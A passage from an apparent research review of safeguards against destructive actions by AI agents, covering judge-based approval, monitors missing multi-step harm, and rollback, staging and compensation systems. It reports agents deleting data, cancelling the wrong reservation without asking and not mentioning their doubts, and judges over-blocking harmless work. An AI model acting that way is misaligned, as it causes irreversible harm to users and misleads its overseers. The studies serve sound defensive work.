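| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the judge reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
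| The 93 file edits that it did not review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0% with Anthropic's 17%. Part of the difference comes from edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. In the tests, these files stood in for jobs and cloud storage. On a real cloud service, the same change would usually require a command that the judge does review, so the 70.3% is the better measure of auto mode's judgment.

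The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected actions from ordinary work that someone thought went too far. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. To tell them apart, a judge often has to know who owns a job or which items a search returned, but auto mode withholds tool results from its judge. The test therefore concentrates on the cases auto mode's design is least suited to, and doesn't show how common they are in everyday use.

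In the riskier settings, the judge missed 74.7% of harmful actions, down from 88.1%, but it also blocked 34.8% of harmless ones, up from 9.2%. It blocked more actions of both kinds without getting much better at distinguishing harmful from harmless. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%. The test used a single agent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and predates the improvements Anthropic announced in August.

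### Letting the judge see what a command does

A judge may also not know what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of an agent that has to clear out old build files and recompile a program. Each project has its own file defining what the clean-up step does, so the same command can delete only files that the computer can regenerate in one project, but delete the source code and its version history in another.

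The Caper system saves a snapshot of the workspace and then runs the command with no network access. It gives the judge a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. Caper keeps the changes if the judge approves them. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. In one test, a routine database update also dropped three tables. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the judge rejected the update. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update that the user needed.

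Wu and colleagues compared the systems on 682 programming tasks in which carelessly following the request would cause harm.

| System | Tasks that ended in harm | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% |
| Claude Code with auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| Claude Code with Caper | 10.0% | 45.5% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 48.6% |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because the harness, agent and judge model were the same in both. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so auto mode may perform differently with Anthropic's own model. All the systems with a judge completed fewer tasks safely than the agent did with no approval, partly because they refused or stopped to ask more often.

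A second test separated missing facts from lack of caution. In each of its 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a tool that contained a hidden deletion or overwrite. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without the report, a judge that read the full conversation allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, these figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%.

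When a model predicted the command's effects instead of observing them, only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but the judge still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Observation mainly helped the judge recognise when suspicious commands were safe.

Observation works less well for the storage example. A trial run of the retention change would show a new setting and no lost data, because the useful snapshot doesn't expire until later. A trial run of the column drop would show the column gone, but the judge would still have to connect this with the shorter retention period. The commands might also go to an outside service, where Caper can't roll back their effects. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their tests includes an attacker who splits a harmful change into commands that each look harmless.

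### The odds for a chain of steps

Suppose a harmful sequence has three steps, and blocking any one of them prevents the harm. If each step looks dangerous by itself, and auto mode has an independent 83% chance of catching each one, the chance of stopping the sequence is 1 − 0.17³, or about 99.5%.

When harm comes from a combination of steps, each step may look innocent. The judge would then block each one about as often as it blocks harmless calls, 0.4% of the time. The chance of stopping a three-step sequence would fall to 1 − 0.996³, or about 1.2%.

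The 99.5% figure is too optimistic even for steps that look dangerous, because a judge's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the judge wrongly decides that "clean up" authorises the first deletion, it will probably decide the same about the next two. If it always makes the same decision about all three steps, the chance of stopping the sequence falls to 83%.

The 1.2% chance of stopping the sequence is probably too low for a judge that can see the earlier calls. If the judge recognises the dangerous combination at the last step half of the time, the chance rises to about 50%. Nearly all of that comes from recognising the combination, so how often judges do this matters far more than their error rate on single actions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI separately reports how often their judges recognise dangerous combinations.

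The closest published figure is from Trębacz and colleagues, who also tested Auto-review on whole runs from the MonitoringBench benchmark. They counted a run as caught if the judge would have rejected any action in it, and it caught 96.1%. They don't say how many of these runs contained an action that was plainly harmful by itself. Counting any rejection can also overstate a judge's accuracy on long runs. A judge that blocks 0.4% of harmless calls at random would block at least one in about 70% of runs with 300 harmless calls, even if it couldn't recognise harm. In the nine-judge experiment by Pandey and colleagues, even the full record of one run was not enough to catch the leaks.

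### Does the agent check before it acts?

An agent with good judgment would not request the harmful call. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents check an assumption before they take an irreversible action. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but two reservations match that name. The agent can search for, open and cancel reservations, and the cancelling tool's description says that its effect is permanent.

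The researchers varied what the search returned. They ran 16 tasks of this kind, five times each, on 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent went ahead without asking.

| What the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reservation, and only one matches | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
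| Both matching reservations | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One of the two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One of the two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| One of the two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |

The earlier agents often cancelled the first reservation they opened, even though the search result showed two. Many mentioned in their reasoning that there were two and cancelled anyway. Agents that opened the second reservation rarely went ahead with the cancellation. The newest models always opened it and never cancelled either reservation without asking.

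An extra instruction to do only what the user's words authorised helped the earlier agents too, cutting the share that acted despite the count from 54% to 9%. But 16 of the 36 agents became so cautious that they acted in at most a quarter of runs even when only one reservation matched. Seven acted when one reservation matched and usually stopped when two did.

A user's claim can make an agent's mistakes less likely or more likely. In another set of tasks, the user asks the agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the search result shows that it contains one item. Among earlier agents that reliably acted when the claim was true, 28% of runs deleted the folder, compared with 67% when the user made no claim. The claim apparently gave the agents something to check. In the reservation tasks, adding "There is only one" raised the share of runs in which the agent acted from 65% to 78%,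 among agents that acted reliably on a single match. Agents seem to check a claim about the record they are working on more readily than a claim about records they haven't opened. The newest models made neither mistake.

### When nothing reveals the danger

The last row of the table shows a limit that a better model can't overcome. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two situations, one with a single matching record and one with two. Let α₁ and α₂ be the probabilities that an agent acts before asking the user anything in the first and second situations. If every lookup available to the agent gives results with the same probabilities in both, then α₁ = α₂, whatever model or instructions the agent uses.

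If the results differ slightly, the two probabilities can differ only slightly. Let ε be the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of possible transcripts. Then |α₁ − α₂| ≤ ε. For example, if ε is 0.05, an agent that acts in 90% of runs with one record must act in at least 85% of runs with two records.

The proof also covers any added check that reads the same transcript, including a learned judge. When the lookups can't distinguish the two situations, the check lowers the probability that the agent acts by the same amount in both. In the storage example, if no lookup can reveal whether a second backup exists, a judge has to block the column drop at every company or at none, even though the loss would be permanent at only some of them. The agent could still ask the user, but that works only if the user knows the answer.

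Zhao and colleagues also tested this problem in a shop customer-service benchmark. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the lookup tool returned only the second customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

Changing the tool fixed the problem without changing the agents. The new version required the customer's street before it returned any account, which by design ruled out changes to the wrong account when customers knew their street and gave it truthfully. The earlier agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one such customer. A database tool could similarly report the retention period and the number of tested backups whenever an agent asks to drop a column. The newest models would probably use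 this information well, since they investigated whenever a count revealed a second record. But Zhao and colleagues did not test mistaken beliefs about ownership or authority, such as an agent's belief that it may use a token found in an unrelated file.

### When the agent can undo the action

Zhao and colleagues accept that an agent may sometimes act on an unconfirmed assumption, provided it tells the user while the action can still be undone. To test this, they gave 13 earlier agents a version of the task in which the tool's description said the action was reversible and a second tool could restore the record.

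Agents that had previously held back now acted more often. When the instruction named an easily identified record and then an ambiguous one, four agents' rates of acting rose by 21 to 44 points. Acting would have been reasonable if the agents had then told the user about the other matching record, but when the search result included a count of two, 11 of the 12 agents that acted mentioned another match in at most half of those runs.

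The researchers did not repeat this test with the newest models, which may be more forthcoming about their doubts. If they are not, making actions reversible could lead to more mistakes that nobody knows to reverse. For example, an agent might drop a database column because a snapshot will keep it for 30 days, and not mention its doubts. The finance department might not notice the loss until the end of the quarter, when the snapshot may have expired.

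## Can undo replace catching the sequence?

In the storage example, the loss became permanent because the agent that dropped the column could also shorten how long snapshots were kept. A guard could try to recognise that combination, or the company could give the agent a login that can change tables but not snapshot settings.

With that login, the agent can still drop the column by mistake, but the last snapshot containing it lasts 30 days, so if someone complains on day 3, restoring the column takes an afternoon. Nobody has to judge whether the column is unused, and no monitor has to record earlier steps. The protection also works if two agents share the task, as long as neither can change how long snapshots last. An agent that wants to shorten that period has to ask the database's owner, who should check for recent drops before agreeing.

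The theorem by Daum and colleagues requires that every action can be undone in every state the agent can reach. Without access to the retention setting, the agent can't reach the state in which a dropped column is soon lost.

### Protecting the copies

The table compares several protections. In each case, the agent cuts retention as far as it can, but never below 1 day, and drops the column within the same hour.

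| Protection | Restorable on day 3? | On day 20? | On day 45? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Agent can't change retention | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent can't set retention below 14 days | Yes | No | No |
| A shorter period applies only to new snapshots | Yes | Yes | No |
| Database hides dropped columns for 7 days before erasing them | Yes | No | No |
| Second account keeps nightly copies for 60 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |

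Applying a shorter retention period only to new snapshots protects less than it appears to in the table. The old snapshots expire 30 days after the change, so if the agent drops a column on day 40, people have only one day to notice.

Hiding data before erasing it is a form of delayed deletion. Railway already had a 48-hour delay, and after the PocketOS accident it applied the delay to requests from programs too. The delay has to be longer than people take to notice a loss. A 48-hour delay would have saved PocketOS's database, but it would not save a column that the finance department only notices is gone on day 3.

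A narrower credential would also have prevented the PocketOS deletion. If the token for managing web addresses had been limited to that task, Railway's server would have rejected the deletion request, however it was worded and whichever program sent it. This protection depends on the service offering such narrow permissions, which Railway did not.

Protecting copies also requires finding every operation that can destroy them. Besides shortening the retention period, an agent may be able to switch off snapshots, delete them, or delete the volume that contains them. An operator who forbids each of these commands is writing another denylist. Keeping a copy in a second account, where the agent has no login, avoids most of this work. Some storage services also let a customer lock a copy for a fixed period, so even an administrator can't delete it early.

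*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes a similar separation for software on one machine. A process that the agent can't modify saves the current state before a destructive step. In the main test, the system blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks, but this result doesn't measure how well the saved state supports recovery.

Locks make some other mistakes impossible to undo. If an agent locks the wrong 50 terabytes for a year, the company has to pay to store them all year. A customer who asks the company to erase their data will also have to wait until the locked copies expire.

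### Compensating for each step

When an agent books a flight or charges a card, another company holds the record, so the operator has no snapshot to restore. Undoing the action requires another one, such as a cancellation or refund.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) developed this idea for databases in *Sagas*. A long transaction can hold database resources and delay other work, so they proposed splitting it into shorter transactions and letting other work run between them. The database system guarantees that either all the shorter transactions finish or compensating transactions amend the ones that did.

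Let T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ be the steps and C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ their compensations. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁. For example, if a traveller books a flight and then a hotel, but the train booking fails, the system cancels the hotel before the flight. The system compensates in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

This differs from restoring a snapshot because other people can act on the intermediate results. While the traveller holds the hotel room, another guest may find the hotel full and go elsewhere. Cancelling the room doesn't bring that guest back, and the traveller may have to pay a fee.

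*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. It records each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning, and which other steps depend on it, then uses these records to decide what to cancel after a failure. It was tested on four scheduling puzzles with models from March 2025. In one, a driver reached the airport at 12:40, and news of a traffic jam arrived at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's revised schedule had him leave for the airport at 1:05. An agent that loses track of completed steps can't be trusted to choose which ones to undo, so the records need to be kept outside its memory. But the puzzles involved no real bookings, so they don't show that the compensations would work.

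In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) tested compensation more directly. Their software logs every tool call. After a failure, it retries, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally runs the compensations in reverse order. It gets pairs such as "book flight" and "cancel flight" from the developer's settings or the tool's description, and otherwise uses a language model to find them.

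In Perera and colleagues' hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. Each system had three attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An ordinary agent failed every time, even with instructions on how to recover. SagaLLM succeeded once and RAC twice. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all of them failed every time. Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it. But the results give little reason to expect that a better model alone would solve the problem.

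Compensation can also do damage. In a test without the usual limits, SagaLLM kept replanning and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. On a real travel site, each unnecessary cancellation could cost a fee or lose a seat.

These systems would do little in the storage example. They normally start compensating after an error, but the retention change and the column drop both succeed. If someone started the process on day 3, the obvious step would be to add the dropped column again, but it would be empty. Copying the data from a snapshot would restore it, but the snapshot expired on day 1.

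RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for that tool. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption, but it means that RAC treats the most dangerous actions as harmless. Waghmare and Sufi treat unknown tools as irreversible, which is safer.

Even a correct compensation is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can fail, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. An error message also doesn't prove that the original action had no effect. A payment may go through even though the confirmation gets lost, so someone has to find out what happened before compensating. If several agents are working at once, undoing one agent's steps may require coordinating with the others, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production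 AI Agents* (2026).

### Holding changes back until the user accepts them

A system can avoid the need for repair by keeping the agent's changes separate at first. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to do this for files. A filesystem is the part of an operating system that handles every program's requests to read or change files. YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the ordinary filesystem. It stores changed files separately and shows the agent the new versions as if they had replaced the originals. The agent can't commit its changes, so the originals stay as they were until the user reviews and commits the new versions.

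After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. If the list shows an unexpected change, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in its history, so the user can still inspect them.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can also ask the user before a command opens a sensitive file. The user's answer can become a rule for that file or folder. The rule applies to any command that tries to open it, and the agent can't change the rule.

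Programming agents already had some undo features, but Zhong and colleagues found large gaps in them. Codex had no rollback, and in three of the six harnesses they examined, rollback covered only changes made with the built-in editing tools. It therefore missed changes made by shell commands, which caused 65% of the damage in their accident reports. Git doesn't solve this, because it tracks only selected files and keeps its history in a folder that an agent can delete. Rolling back a whole filesystem can discard the user's own unrelated changes.

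To test YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, a tool for checking code also deleted source files. Some commands ran a readable script, while others ran a compiled program whose source code the agent didn't have. Without YoloFS, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other task, it examined the program and asked the user first.

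With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it in eight of the 11 tasks, though nobody had told it to look for destructive changes. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but considered it normal. The original files were still intact in all 11 tasks because nobody had committed the changes.

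The test did not measure whether a person would have rejected the last three changes. Users who approve nearly every prompt may also skim a final list of changes, especially after a long session. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easier to notice than it would be among thousands of changed files.

YoloFS made little difference to ordinary work. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the average number of user interactions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. Reading and writing large files was at most 2% slower than on the ordinary filesystem. In a longer test with the Linux source code, the main slowdown was an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

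Staging protects files from harm caused by a combination of commands without having to recognise that harm, because the agent's commands cannot change the originals until the user commits. In the accident with the mirror copy, the developer would have seen a list of some 48,000 deletions in a project the agent was supposed to leave alone. However, YoloFS currently runs only on Linux, and that accident happened on Windows. YoloFS also covers only files, so it would not have prevented the column drop on a remote database server.

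### Later work and outside effects

Restoring old data can destroy newer data, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests. A cautious procedure restores a file only if nobody has changed it since the agent did. In their tests, this never erased later work, but it left the agent's mistake in place whenever someone had since edited the file.

The finance department faces the same problem on day 3. If the company receives 200 orders a day, restoring the whole database to its state before the drop would erase about 600 orders. A technician should instead copy back only the missing column, but someone will then have to fill in its values for the 600 new orders. This work grows the longer the loss goes unnoticed, even if the snapshot survives.

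Undoing one agent's work can also erase that of others. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a user's complaint that undoing one Cursor agent's changes also reversed those of unrelated agents.

Outside effects are harder to undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that they often can't literally be undone, because the agent doesn't own the affected records. Of the 435 works on agents covered in this survey, only 27 offered any rollback mechanism. An operator can delay some outside effects, including some disclosures, to leave a short time for canceling them. For example, the operator can hold each email for ten minutes before sending it.

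### Restoring the agent does not restore the world

Many harnesses save checkpoints of an agent's conversation and progress so that the agent can continue from the last one after a crash. But a checkpoint doesn't include the state of a bank account that the agent has just used.

Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that pays someone $500. It gives the payment a reference number, which the bank uses to recognise repeated requests. The next step crashes, and the harness restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment. An ordinary program would send the same reference number again, and the bank would ignore the duplicate. A language model instead generates a new number, so the bank treats the request as a new payment and the recipient gets $1,000 in total.

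The researchers tested this with Claude Code running an open model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. Restoring a checkpoint led to a duplicate action in all ten trials, while ten trials without a restore produced none. They placed the checkpoint just before the irreversible step, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But users had reported repeated actions or similar problems with all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, and none guaranteed that each tool call would take effect exactly once.

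Restoring an agent can also restore an approval it has already used. In the same experiments, a service that kept a record of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a model compares each new call with the log. If the call repeats an earlier one, the agent receives the recorded result and the action doesn't run again. If it differs, for example in the recipient, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. They did not test this system, and the model making the comparison could be wrong. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) presents a machine-checked specification of how software should resume after an interruption, tests of five frameworks and a repair.

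A simpler fix is for the harness to calculate the reference number from the task, recipient and amount. The bank would then recognise the duplicate, but it would also ignore a second, identical payment that the user intended as part of the same task.

### When confinement costs too much work

Users often turn off safeguards that interfere with ordinary work. Zhong and colleagues link 41 of their 290 reports to sandboxes that were too strict for the work or too loose to prevent harm. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, software builds or access to graphics processors. The harness would then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

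Their tests of routine file tasks show roughly how much work strict limits can block. Google's Gemini CLI, which denied access outside the project folder by default, completed 92% of tasks inside the project but only 55% of those that used files elsewhere. It may have trailed other agents partly because its model was less capable, but blocked access accounted for most of its failures. With YoloFS, which asked the user about outside files instead of refusing access, Claude Code completed all the tasks in both groups.

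Delayed deletion can also defeat the purpose of a task. If an agent deletes 10 terabytes a day and the system keeps everything for another week, the company pays to store 70 extra terabytes. An agent that has to clear a full disk frees no space until the week is over, and may look for another way to free it. Staging has a similar drawback in an emergency, because a repair to a broken website doesn't help customers until someone commits it.

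Confinement is therefore too burdensome when it withholds something the agent needs all the time. An agent that occasionally suggests a shorter retention period can ask the database's owner. But an agent that adjusts retention on 500 databases would send the owner 500 requests, and the owner would probably stop reading them. If the database service enforced a 14-day minimum, the agent could work without asking. If snapshot costs are proportional to the number of days kept, cutting retention from 30 days to 14 saves 53%. Cutting it to 1 day saves 97%, but leaves 13 fewer days for someone to notice a mistake.
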